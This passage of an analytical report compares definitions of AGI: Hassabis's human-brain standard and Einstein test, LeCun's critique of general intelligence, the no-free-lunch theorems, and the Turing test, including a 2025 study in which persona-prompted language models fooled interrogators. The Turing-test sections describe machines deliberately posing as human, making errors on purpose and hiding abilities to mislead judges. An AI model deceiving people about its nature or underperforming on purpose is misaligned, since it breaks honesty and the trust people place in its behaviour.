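For his doctorate at University College London, Hassabis studied patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that memory depends on. Doctors had long known that such patients have amnesia, and he found that they also could not imagine new experiences. According to tianpan.co, he concluded from this that a machine that recognises patterns but cannot project what it knows into unfamiliar situations is not really general.

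In 2010, the year he founded DeepMind with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. His talk was titled "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI", according to the notes for DeepMind's podcast episode *Demis Hassabis*.

In an interview with the investor Harry Stebbings, transcribed by Versolexis, Hassabis said that DeepMind had always been very consistent in defining AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He chose that standard because the brain is the "only existence proof" that general intelligence is possible. DeepMind may have been less consistent in its early years than he remembers. UX Magazine's *Inside The Infinity Machine*, the notes to a conversation with Mallaby, describes the people who built DeepMind as unsure that they had a definition of intelligence.

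Hassabis's definition is about what a system can do. A machine that remembered, planned and reasoned as well as people do would meet it even if nothing inside it resembled a brain. In this report's terms, the machine must be human-level in every cognitive respect but need not be humanlike.

Hassabis and Legg both look to the brain for ideas about how to build AGI. Hassabis suggested to Stebbings that machines might learn continually through something like sleep, when the brain replays the day's memories and works some of them into what it already knows. Legg compares the text a language model is processing to a person's working memory, and the model's trained weights to the synapses of the cortex. He thinks the models lack something in between that would do the job of the hippocampus.

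A remark Hassabis made to Fry, in another transcript from Versolexis, makes it less clear what "all" covers. He suggested that researchers could build an AGI, treat it as a simulation of the mind, and compare it with a real mind to find out what is special about people, possibly creativity, emotions or dreaming. An AGI without emotions or dreams might still have every *cognitive* capability. Creativity is harder to set aside. If an AGI could turn out to lack it, the definition cannot require it, but Hassabis soon afterwards proposed a test that does.

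### The argument from the brain

Hassabis has given his reasons in interviews and not as a formal argument, but a reader can reconstruct one from them:

1. The human brain is the only proven case of general intelligence.
2. Its abilities therefore show what general intelligence needs.
3. A system that lacks one of these abilities is not general.

If all this is right, an AGI must have every cognitive ability that people have.

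The brain is a proven case of general intelligence only if human intelligence is general. The AI researcher Yann LeCun denies that it is, and Hassabis replied, as The Decoder reported, that brains are "extremely general". Even if he is right, the brain would show only that general intelligence is possible, not that it must be humanlike. Similarly, someone who knew of no prime number but 2 could be sure that primes exist, but would be wrong to conclude that they must all be even. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that some researchers likewise regard the human brain as just one form of cognitive architecture and deny that intelligence has to follow human models.

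Nobody can tell from a single example of general intelligence which of its features are essential, so requiring a particular ability needs a separate argument. There is a good one for continual learning, which Hassabis told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, "has not been cracked yet". A system that cannot learn after its training ends can do only what the training prepared it for, which limits its range whether or not anyone compares it with a person. A similar argument supports requiring the ability to plan over many years, which Hassabis also lists as missing.

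This argument is much harder to make for recognising faces. People are very good at it, presumably because they live among other people, but a machine that was bad at it could still succeed at an enormous range of tasks. The brain is a good place to look for abilities that generality might require, but each ability still needs a separate argument that generality requires it. Once there is such an argument, the case for the ability no longer depends on the brain having it.

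The claim that a system lacking one ability is not general is hard to apply to people. The patients Hassabis studied could not properly form new memories or imagine new experiences. Yet people with this kind of amnesia usually keep language and much of their ability to reason, and few would say they have lost their general intelligence. The researchers whose work Johnson describes similarly object that no individual can do every cognitive task. Hassabis could answer that he means the human mind as such, not any one person's, but then no single brain would be an example of what he is defining.

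He makes a better argument from what he calls jaggedness. He told Stebbings that current systems are amazing at certain things when a question comes in one form, but can fail at something quite elementary when it comes in a slightly different form. A general intelligence should not fail in this way. If a system solves a problem but fails when the problem is reworded, its range is narrower than its first success suggested. Such failures would count against a machine's generality even if there were no humans to compare it with.

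People's abilities are uneven too. In the psychologist Peter Wason's card puzzle, most people choose the wrong cards when checking an abstract rule about letters and numbers, but most choose correctly when a rule of the same logical form is about who may drink alcohol. A standard for general intelligence therefore cannot require perfect consistency, and someone would have to decide how many failures to allow and how basic they may be.

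How jagged a machine looks also depends on which tasks it is tested on. Nobody speaks 150 languages, so a list of tasks that language models do well could make people look jagged. Legg and Hassabis both start from tasks that people can do. Legg is at least as strict as Hassabis about jaggedness, because a machine fails his test if there is even one of these tasks it can't do.

### The Einstein test

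Hassabis seems to set a higher standard than minimal AGI when he discusses creativity. In February 2026, he proposed giving an AI system only the knowledge available in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Tasneem Kanchwala reports this version in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal profile for another version, in which the system's knowledge stops at 1901 and it has to reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Hassabis had raised a similar question in an earlier interview, asking whether a system that plays Go like a world champion could have invented the game.

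The two versions are different problems. With the 1911 cutoff, the machine would start with special relativity and Einstein's 1907 idea that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. It would then have to work out general relativity, which requires difficult mathematics. With the 1901 cutoff, it would have none of Einstein's work on relativity, but special relativity requires much simpler mathematics.

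The cutoff is needed because modern text often discusses general relativity, and a tester could not tell whether a system trained on that text was deriving the theory or recalling it. But the cutoff also makes a failure hard to interpret. Language models learn from trillions of words or parts of words, and far less text survives from before 1911, so a system might fail because it had too little to learn from. The testers, who know the theory, would also have to avoid giving it away in their questions.

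Almost no human could pass Hassabis's Einstein test. According to the Greek article *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("The Einstein Test in Artificial Intelligence"), Elon Musk objected that Einstein was an exception among humans and that the test in effect defines superintelligence. Two months before Hassabis proposed the test, Legg explained his threshold for minimal AGI to Fry by saying that a typical person is not going to be a Mozart or an Einstein.

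This objection is especially difficult for Hassabis because it conflicts with his reason for using a human standard. If general intelligence requires passing the Einstein test, neither the emulation nor the average adult whose brain it copies has it, and only a handful of exceptional brains would serve as the existence proof. But if ordinary brains are extremely general, as Hassabis told LeCun, a machine can be general without passing the test.

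A defender could say that the test is for a type of system, not an individual. Einstein's brain presumably had the same basic design as other people's, so a machine design that never produced an Einstein, no matter how many copies ran or how varied their training was, would lack something the human design has. On this interpretation, the machine should get many attempts, as humanity did, and one success would be enough. Alternatively, passing could be strong evidence of creativity without being a condition for AGI. Exame presents the test in roughly this way, as an illustration of the leap Hassabis expects, but the Greek article presents it as a criterion for real creativity, long-term planning and understanding of the physical world.

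Passing the Einstein test would not show that a system was general, either. A program built to search for physical theories might discover general relativity but be unable to plan a holiday. Legg makes the same objection to the million-dollar test, which a trading algorithm might pass even if it could do nothing else. Hassabis would presumably need to combine the Einstein test with his requirement that a system's abilities not be jagged.

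OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The Greek article concludes that this would not pass the Einstein test. It quotes Giorgos Evangelopoulos, who argues that such systems are impressive at finding an answer once somebody else has set up the problem and shown them where to look. He thinks people still have to choose which questions matter. By this standard, the Einstein test may itself give too much help, since asking a machine for a new theory of gravity tells it which question to work on.

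### One definition with two readings

In September 2026, Legg and Hassabis signed the same definition of AGI in the launch essay of the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on the subject. They direct the institute with James Manyika, a Google executive who is also listed as an author. According to Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, the three require an AGI to have "all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain". They acknowledge that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, but they expect those gaps to close soon.

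This is very close to the wording Hassabis had used with Stebbings, but Legg still used his own scale. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* relates that Legg told the Financial Times, in an interview published on the day of the launch, that he was still comfortable with his forecast of a 50 per cent chance of minimal AGI by 2028. He also thought it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived, as executives at OpenAI and Nvidia had done. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), adds that he thought OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, did not meet even OpenAI's own definition of AGI.

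Legg could sign the essay without contradicting himself, because the phrase "all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain" does not specify whose brain. If it means what a typical brain can do, it describes minimal AGI. If it means everything any brain has ever done, it describes full AGI, and the standard includes Einstein's work. Both readings require the machine to have the full breadth of human cognition, but they differ on how good it has to be.

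Hassabis's forecasts do not show which reading he prefers. Around 2010 he and Legg predicted that AGI would take about 20 years, and he told Stebbings that this was pretty much on track. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that in January 2026 he said current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that his estimate shortened from five to ten years in December 2025 to around 2030, or possibly sooner, by May 2026. In October he told the Wall Street Journal that he expected AGI within two to three years, in a profile that Mint also published as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

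If Hassabis means full AGI, he is now more optimistic than Legg was in December 2025, when Legg's estimates put it in the early 2030s. If he means something closer to minimal AGI, their dates are nearly the same. Legg told Fry he often finds that people who give very different dates for AGI are using different definitions. Two people who give similar dates could also be using different definitions.

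## Whether human intelligence is itself general

Hassabis's argument for a human standard depends on the brain being an example of general intelligence. In December 2025, Turing Award winner Yann LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that the phrase really means human-level intelligence, and that humans are highly specialised. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

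According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning. But he argued that the architecture of a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and foundation models, the large AI models behind today's chatbots, as approximate Turing machines.

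LeCun and three co-authors answered him two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny confusing the two ideas, because they think people have neither kind of intelligence. They argue that people cannot act intelligently in all computable environments or adapt to every computable task. Even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, which they doubt, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, people feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

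### Counting the possible functions

LeCun had tried to show how small the sliver is in an earlier interview with Lex Fridman, the AI Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. Suppose that each is either on or off. Recognising a cat then means assigning a yes or a no to every possible pattern of fibres, which mathematicians call a Boolean function. Two fibres have four patterns, and so 2^4, or 16, possible functions. Three fibres have eight patterns and 256 functions. With ten fibres the number of functions has 309 digits, and with a million it is 2^(2^1,000,000). LeCun gave the figure as 2^1,000,000, which is the number of patterns and greatly understates the number of functions.

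He is right that the visual cortex can compute hardly any of these functions, but the same is true of any physical system. A device that stores N bits has at most 2^N states, so a device that could represent every function would need 2^1,000,000 bits of memory, and the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. Nearly all the functions are also arbitrary, with no description much shorter than a list of the answer for every pattern, so a learner that fails at one of them has not missed a rule.

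LeCun's other example, a thought experiment, is harder to dismiss. A surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerve and inserts a device that rearranges the fibres in a fixed random order. All the information still reaches the brain, but neighbouring points of the picture now arrive at distant parts of the visual cortex, where cells connect mainly to cells nearby. LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people. If he is right, the brain relies on neighbouring points usually belonging together, and it does badly when they are scattered, even though the problem is just as orderly. A learning algorithm with no assumptions about which inputs are neighbours would do equally well with either arrangement.

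However, a person can use more than the visual cortex. A scientist with recordings from the scrambled nerve could notice which fibres tend to switch on together, infer that they were originally neighbours, and write a program to restore the picture. Whether that counts as solving the problem depends on whether human intelligence includes the tools people make.

LeCun also suspects that people miss structure they cannot imagine. Physicists describe a gas by a few numbers, such as pressure and temperature, and treat the remaining details of its molecules' motion as disorder. He suggested to Fridman that this motion might have a strong pattern that people are not built to perceive. Nobody can rule this out, but it provides no way to estimate how much people miss.

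### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result that Hassabis had accepted as a practical constraint. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, reviews the family of theorems that he began developing in the 1990s. They prove that no method of learning or search performs better than any other when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. For learning, the average counts only cases outside the training data, because a method could otherwise gain by memorising.

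A small example shows why. A learner sees the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and has to predict the third. The table shows how three prediction rules perform on every possible sequence.

| Sequence | Repeat the second bit | Reverse the second bit | Always predict 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | right | wrong | right |
| 001 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 010 | wrong | right | right |
| 011 | right | wrong | wrong |
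| 100 | right | wrong | right |
| 101 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 110 | wrong | right | right |
| 111 | right | wrong | wrong |
| Total right | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No other rule would do better, because each opening pair of bits occurs in two sequences, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, and any prediction is right for exactly one of them.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a fuller version, in which someone predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. The predictor needs an answer for each of seven possible histories, including the empty one on the first morning, so there are 2^7, or 128, possible methods. Each method makes no mistakes on one of the eight possible sequences, one mistake on each of three others, two mistakes on each of another three, and three mistakes on the last, so its average error rate across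 the eight sequences is one half.

The result depends on treating all eight sequences as equally likely. The first two bits then carry no information about the third, which is why Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard equal weighting as an assumption that learning is impossible. If each bit instead matches the one before it nine times in ten, the rule "repeat the second bit" is right 90 per cent of the time and "reverse the second bit" is right 10 per cent of the time.

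*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* explains that, for search problems, the theorem holds exactly when every problem in the set is equally likely and the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling a problem's values among its possible solutions always gives another problem in the set. In a search for the highest point in a landscape, for example, the height at one spot is a clue to the height nearby, because real hills rise gradually. Shuffling the heights destroys that clue, and a set that included every shuffled landscape would consist almost entirely of noise. The paper reports that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form such a set.

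Real data has structure of this sort. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that almost no data drawn uniformly at random can be compressed much, whereas real datasets compress very well. Neural networks have a matching bias toward simple patterns. Even the biases of networks designed for images are useful on tabular data that bears little resemblance to images, which suggests that a single learner can handle many kinds of problem.

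*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that if the theorem's assumption held, general intelligence would be futile, which contradicts our experience. LeCun would not accept this argument, since he thinks our experience of being general is an illusion. His objection does not apply to the evidence from compression, which does not rely on that experience.

Wolpert cautions that showing the real world does not weight all problems equally is not enough to favour any particular method, because the method also has to suit the world. If bits usually alternated, the method "reverse the second bit" would do best. The theorem therefore allows a system to be general across problems that share this world's structure, but such a system must do worse on problems that lack it, which is roughly what Hassabis had conceded.

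Goldfeder and colleagues argue for a stronger conclusion, that any definition of AGI covering everything computable is infeasible. They cite a theorem that no algorithm is best at every problem, and they argue that a finite amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. But a general system does not have to be the best at anything. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates the theorem with a general-purpose method that performs moderately on all kinds of problem.

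The energy argument also depends on each task needing its own share of effort, but someone who has learned to count sheep does not have to learn to count again for coins. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning related tasks together can help, but reply that unrelated tasks can interfere with each other. This interference is a reason to expect limits on a system's range, but it does not show how narrow those limits are.

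### What a Turing machine can learn

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can compute anything any computer can, given the right program. A person with unlimited paper and patience could follow such a program by hand, so Hassabis has a good case that the brain is universal in this sense.

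An ordinary laptop is also universal in Turing's sense, if somebody keeps adding memory. It is universal whether it is running a chess program or sitting idle. The imitator, which cannot learn anything, could run on the same laptop. Universality is a property of the hardware, and we can infer very little from it about what a particular program on that hardware can do.

Hassabis spoke of learning, which is harder than computing. A machine can compute something with a program that somebody supplies, but to learn it, the machine has to find a suitable program from examples. It could try every program in turn, but there are 2^200 programs of 200 bits, about the length of 25 typed characters. At a billion billion programs a second, testing them all would take more than a trillion trillion times the age of the universe.

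Even unlimited time would not make the claim literally true. For any program that always gives a prediction for the next bit of a sequence, a second program can run the first and output the opposite of each prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, but the first program gets every bit wrong, however many earlier bits it is given. So no single program can learn every computable sequence. If a program could reproduce what a brain does, the brain would have the same limit.

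The second program would then have to contain a simulation of the brain, so nobody is likely to come across such a sequence by accident. Hassabis was writing a social media post and may have meant only that brains can learn a huge variety of things. In that case his claim is much more plausible, but the theory of computation no longer supports it.

### How wide the human range is

The two sides also disagree about chess. LeCun said on the podcast that people are terrible at it because they lack the speed and memory to explore many lines of play. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player ever, is not objectively good at chess, because a program that is easy to write can beat him. By "objectively" they seem to mean "compared with computers", which is still a comparison with a particular group of players. They also confuse how well someone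 performs with how many things they can do. A mediocre chess player who can cook, read a map and comfort a friend can do far more things than Deep Blue.

Hassabis's better reply was that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people adapt very well only to the kinds of tasks they evolved to handle. But people did not evolve to do calculus. If abilities that evolved for finding food and getting along with neighbours are also enough for calculus, they have a very wide range.

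The 747 is limited evidence about what a single brain can do, because it was the work of thousands of people who had textbooks, instruments and a long engineering tradition. A list of human achievements also leaves out whatever people have never been able to do or imagine.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, treat general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. On this view, general intelligence comes in degrees, and no finite being could be completely general. People would fail at almost everything in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and they cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no neutral way to weigh these goals and environments against one another, so they doubt that a single scale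 could rank every kind of mind. But they accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

"General" is still a useful term for comparing systems over a stated range of tasks. One system can be more general than another because it can already do more of those tasks or because it can learn more of them. François Chollet likewise holds that generality is always relative to such a range. Solving every possible problem and being universal in Turing's sense are not useful criteria for general intelligence, because nothing meets the first and almost any computer meets the second. People are very general over the tasks that arise in human life, and apparently over many that they did not evolve to do. Hassabis can therefore keep his premise that the brain is an example of general intelligence, as long as he specifies the range.

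### LeCun's alternative goal

Goldfeder and colleagues would rather drop the word "general". They propose that researchers aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks outside the human domain. They measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. LeCun made a similar point in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. He quoted a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget that describes intelligence as "what you do when you don't know".

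Goldfeder and colleagues require a good definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they fault seven definitions of AGI for failing one or more of these requirements. They reject OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work, because evaluators would have to test an ever-growing set of tasks. SAI avoids this problem only if a few tests of learning speed can stand in for the rest. One system might learn languages in an hour and machinery in a month, while another did the reverse, and someone would have to decide which skill mattered more. Goldfeder and colleagues leave a related choice open by declining to define which tasks outside the human domain are useful.

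It is also unclear what sort of thing would have SAI. The definition describes an intelligence that can adapt to any human task, but the paper recommends building specialists, such as separate AIs for folding proteins and laundry. Its main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which succeeded by concentrating on a single problem. The definition and the recommendation are compatible if SAI belongs to a learning method that can produce a specialist for any task. Goldfeder and colleagues also mention models that send each query to a specialised component. To a user, such a model is still one system with a wide range, so a machine can be specialised internally and still be called general.

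Early replies disagreed more about the paper's recommendation that AI specialise than about whether human intelligence is general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence: Immediate Thoughts* (2026), a blog post, accepts that human intelligence is specialised but disputes the paper's case for specialised AI. Machine Learning Times' *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* supports the paper.

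None of the four imagined machines achieves SAI. The imitator and the collection cannot adapt. The nonhuman learner adapts well but could not learn to outdo people at conversation, which is a task humans can do. The emulation fails because it learns no better than the adult it copies. Although Goldfeder and colleagues object to making humans the measure of intelligence, their definition uses human abilities to set both the tasks a machine must master and the level it must beat.

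## Passing for human: the Turing test

Goldfeder and colleagues compare machines with people task by task. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a single comparison, which tests whether someone exchanging typed messages with a machine and a person can tell which is which. To pass, the machine has to behave like a person. Human-level ability is not enough, and anything the machine does much better than people can give it away.

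### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about a party game. Settling the original question by how people ordinarily use the word "think" would amount to an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. In the game, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

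Turing left it unclear whether the interrogator is now looking for a woman or for a human being. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), take him literally. On their reading, the machine pretends to be a woman, and the interrogator never suspects that a machine is playing. But later in his own paper Turing has a man play against the machine, and most people since have understood the game as a contest to seem human.

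Typed messages hide the players' looks and voices, which Turing thought irrelevant, but still let the interrogator raise almost any subject. In his sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, sets a chess problem and asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer, given after about 30 seconds, is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error at first, but he later says that a machine playing the game would get some sums wrong on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would expose it.

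Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Others have used this forecast as a pass mark. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed because, as the Daily Dot reported, it fooled 33 per cent of the judges. By the standard in Turing's original question, the chatbot would have had to fool judges as often as a man pretending to be a woman does, and that percentage can only be found by running the game with people.

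### A definition or a sign

Turing foresaw the objection that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does", and so lose the game. He called the objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if some machine does play the game well. This reply works only if passing is a sufficient sign of thinking and not a requirement for it. Finishing a marathon shows that someone is fit, but a definition of fitness would also have to include the many fit people who have never run one.

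Many readers took the game as a definition anyway. Turing himself called it a test, although *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* claims that he was always careful to call it a game and blames commentators for introducing the word "test". He wrote of "our test" when answering Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon who held that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote sonnets because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing pointed out that examiners already play a two-person version of the game when they question students aloud to find out whether they understand something or have learnt it "parrot fashion". He doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss a machine that could defend its choice of words in a sonnet as well as a good student could. Passing an oral examination is evidence of understanding, but nobody treats it as the definition of understanding.

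Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), explains that if passing the test were the operational definition of intelligence, the test could never be mistaken. It would then make no sense to ask whether a machine had fooled gullible judges, or whether another had failed for some irrelevant reason. People can sensibly ask both questions, and the answers are largely independent of each other.

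### Whether an intelligent machine must pass

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, accepts that anything that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, but argues that many intelligent things would fail. He imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there cannot agree on what flying is, so they decide to certify a machine as flying only if they can never tell it apart from a real seagull on radar. Their test rightly rejects bullets and soap bubbles, but it also rejects helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds, because it detects only seagull-like flight.

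French uses what he calls subcognitive questions, which probe unconscious associations, to show that the Turing test has the same fault. The day before the test, the interrogator asks them of a group of people from the human player's culture. In one task, people decide as fast as they can whether a string of letters is a word. They recognise "butter" sooner if they have just seen "bread". In another, they rate made-up names from 0 to 10. "Flugblogs" is a terrible name for a breakfast cereal, but "Flugly" would suit a child's teddy bear, probably because it calls up "snugly" and "cuddly". The interrogator can also use everyday words, for example by asking how good dry leaves are as hiding places. During the test, she asks both players the same questions and identifies the human as the one whose answers are closer to the group's average.

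French argues that no programmer could write in all these associations and that a machine could acquire them only by experiencing the world as people do. Even a harmless physical difference would show. Someone with eyes on their knees would have different associations with crawling, bicycles and long trousers, though nobody thinks eye position has anything to do with intelligence. Banning questions that probe these associations would not help, because questions about analogies and categories also draw on them, and any good test of intelligence has to include analogies and categories.

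French's prediction that machines would fail now looks doubtful. Peter Turney (2001) replied that a computer without a body could answer subcognitive questions using statistics from a very large collection of text. Language models learn from far more text than Turney had, and that text, written by millions of people, contains many of the associations French had in mind. His scoring rule might even favour such a model, because the interrogator chooses whoever is closer to the average, and a model that had learned the average could beat a person with unusual tastes.

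French restated his claim in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000) as one about a "rigorously administered" test, which would rule out a few minutes of small talk. His main conclusion holds even if a machine does well on his questions, because a machine that rates "Flugly" as people do has learned something about people. The nonhuman learner might rate it quite differently and still master any unfamiliar environment.

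Hayes and Ford object that, to win, a machine must hide whatever it does better than people, watch the impression it is making, and persuade the judge that its human opponent is the machine. They conclude that researchers who aimed at the test would build "an artificial con artist". They had seen this happen at the Loebner competition, a contest based on a restricted Turing test, where the winning program sometimes mistyped a word and then corrected it at human typing speed. Some judges also took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-constructed paragraphs. Shieber (1993), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, had already argued that the contest had no clear purpose and came too early to be useful.

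Deceiving a determined judge takes a good deal of intelligence, so a pass is still reasonable evidence of it, but these objections make the test a poor goal. Hayes and Ford compare it with early attempts at flight, when inventors copied feathers and flapping because birds were their only example, and progress came after they stopped. Hayes and Ford add that a dog would lose every imitation game, though dogs plainly have some cognition. The test also can't measure a machine's partial success, because a machine that gives itself away in a tenth of its replies will nearly always lose.

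### Whether passing is enough

Block set out to describe a machine that would pass the Turing test without having any intelligence. A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Suppose a large team of programmers lists every such conversation in which one party's replies make sense throughout. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.

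When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second line. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and types the fourth line of one of them. It continues this way until the hour is over. Every reply is sensible, but the programmers thought of each one beforehand, and Block holds that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Brilliant play by this method is not evidence that the player is brilliant.

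An obvious objection is that nobody could build the table, and Block himself gives figures that support it. He supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation uses about 100 of them, which gives 10^1,500 possible conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Storing only one reply to each thing the interrogator might type would shrink the table greatly, but if the interrogator types half of the 100 sentences, the table would still need about 10^750 branches.

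Block answers that the machine only has to be conceivable. A definition of intelligence has to hold in imaginary cases too. Similarly, a definition of life that included paper clips would be wrong even if nobody had ever made one. One could amend the definition to count a machine as intelligent if it replies sensibly without needing a table that grows explosively with the length of the conversation. But this condition concerns how the machine works inside, and Block's point was that behaviour alone does not determine whether a machine is intelligent.

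Block's argument shows that passing the Turing test can't define intelligence, but it does much less to weaken passing as a sign of intelligence. No real machine could store a table of replies for every possible conversation, so a machine that got through an hour of searching questions would have to produce its replies in some more efficient way, possibly by being intelligent. Block's other suggestion is more troubling in practice. Real people lose concentration, misread questions and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as they do might manage with a modest table and some tricks. It would need fewer tricks if the conversation were shorter and more predictable.

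Block also thinks that a computer with no table would not be intelligent if it reproduced a person's replies by calculating the movement of every particle in the person's body. He suggests the same may be true of a machine that calculates the states of the person's neurons, which is close to what the emulation does. This is much less convincing than the toaster comparison. Unlike the table, which contains answers that somebody else thought of, the simulated brain has to work out an answer to a question nobody foresaw, and it does so by the same steps as the original.

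Whether a machine that passes the test is an AGI is a separate question, because Block uses "intelligent" to mean only having thought or reason, while AGI also requires breadth. An interrogator who can raise any subject can test breadth, and one who teaches the players something new can test learning. The imitator would fool a judge who only asks about the weekend, but such a judge tests neither breadth nor learning.

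### The 2025 experiment

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that OpenAI's GPT-4 passed in 49.7 per cent of online games with its best instructions, while human players passed in 66 per cent. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), they used the harder three-player form, in which the interrogator compares a machine directly with a person. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research.

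Each participant played eight rounds, either as an interrogator or as a human witness. The interrogator used a split screen resembling a messaging app, with a person on one side and a machine on the other. After talking to both for up to five minutes, the interrogator judged which one was human and gave a reason. After exclusions there were 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

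Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, each with two sets of instructions. The minimal set told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona set also told it to play an introverted 19-year-old who liked video games and internet culture. These instructions had the model use some slang, leave off full stops, usually reply in fewer than five words and not pretend to know much about the world. Both sets included background such as recent news, and the software delayed each reply to imitate reading, thinking and typing.

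For comparison, the study included GPT-4o, an older model given the minimal instructions, and ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA looks for key words and turns the user's sentences into questions. If someone types that their father is afraid of everybody, it may ask what else comes to mind when they think of their father.

The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human. Guessing would give 50.

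| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, minimal instructions | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Hayes and Ford had objected that the Turing test is a poorly designed experiment because a machine passes when judges find no difference between it and a person, and careless judges miss real differences. ELIZA was included partly to address this objection. Interrogators usually identified it as the machine, so they were not simply guessing. GPT-4.5 with the persona also did better than a pass requires, since both groups chose it as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person.

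ELIZA's score is a reason to be cautious about Turing's figure of 70 per cent. Interrogators recruited through Prolific identified ELIZA correctly in about 73 per cent of games, so a 1960s program that relies on keyword tricks came within about three points of his forecast.

### What the interrogators went by

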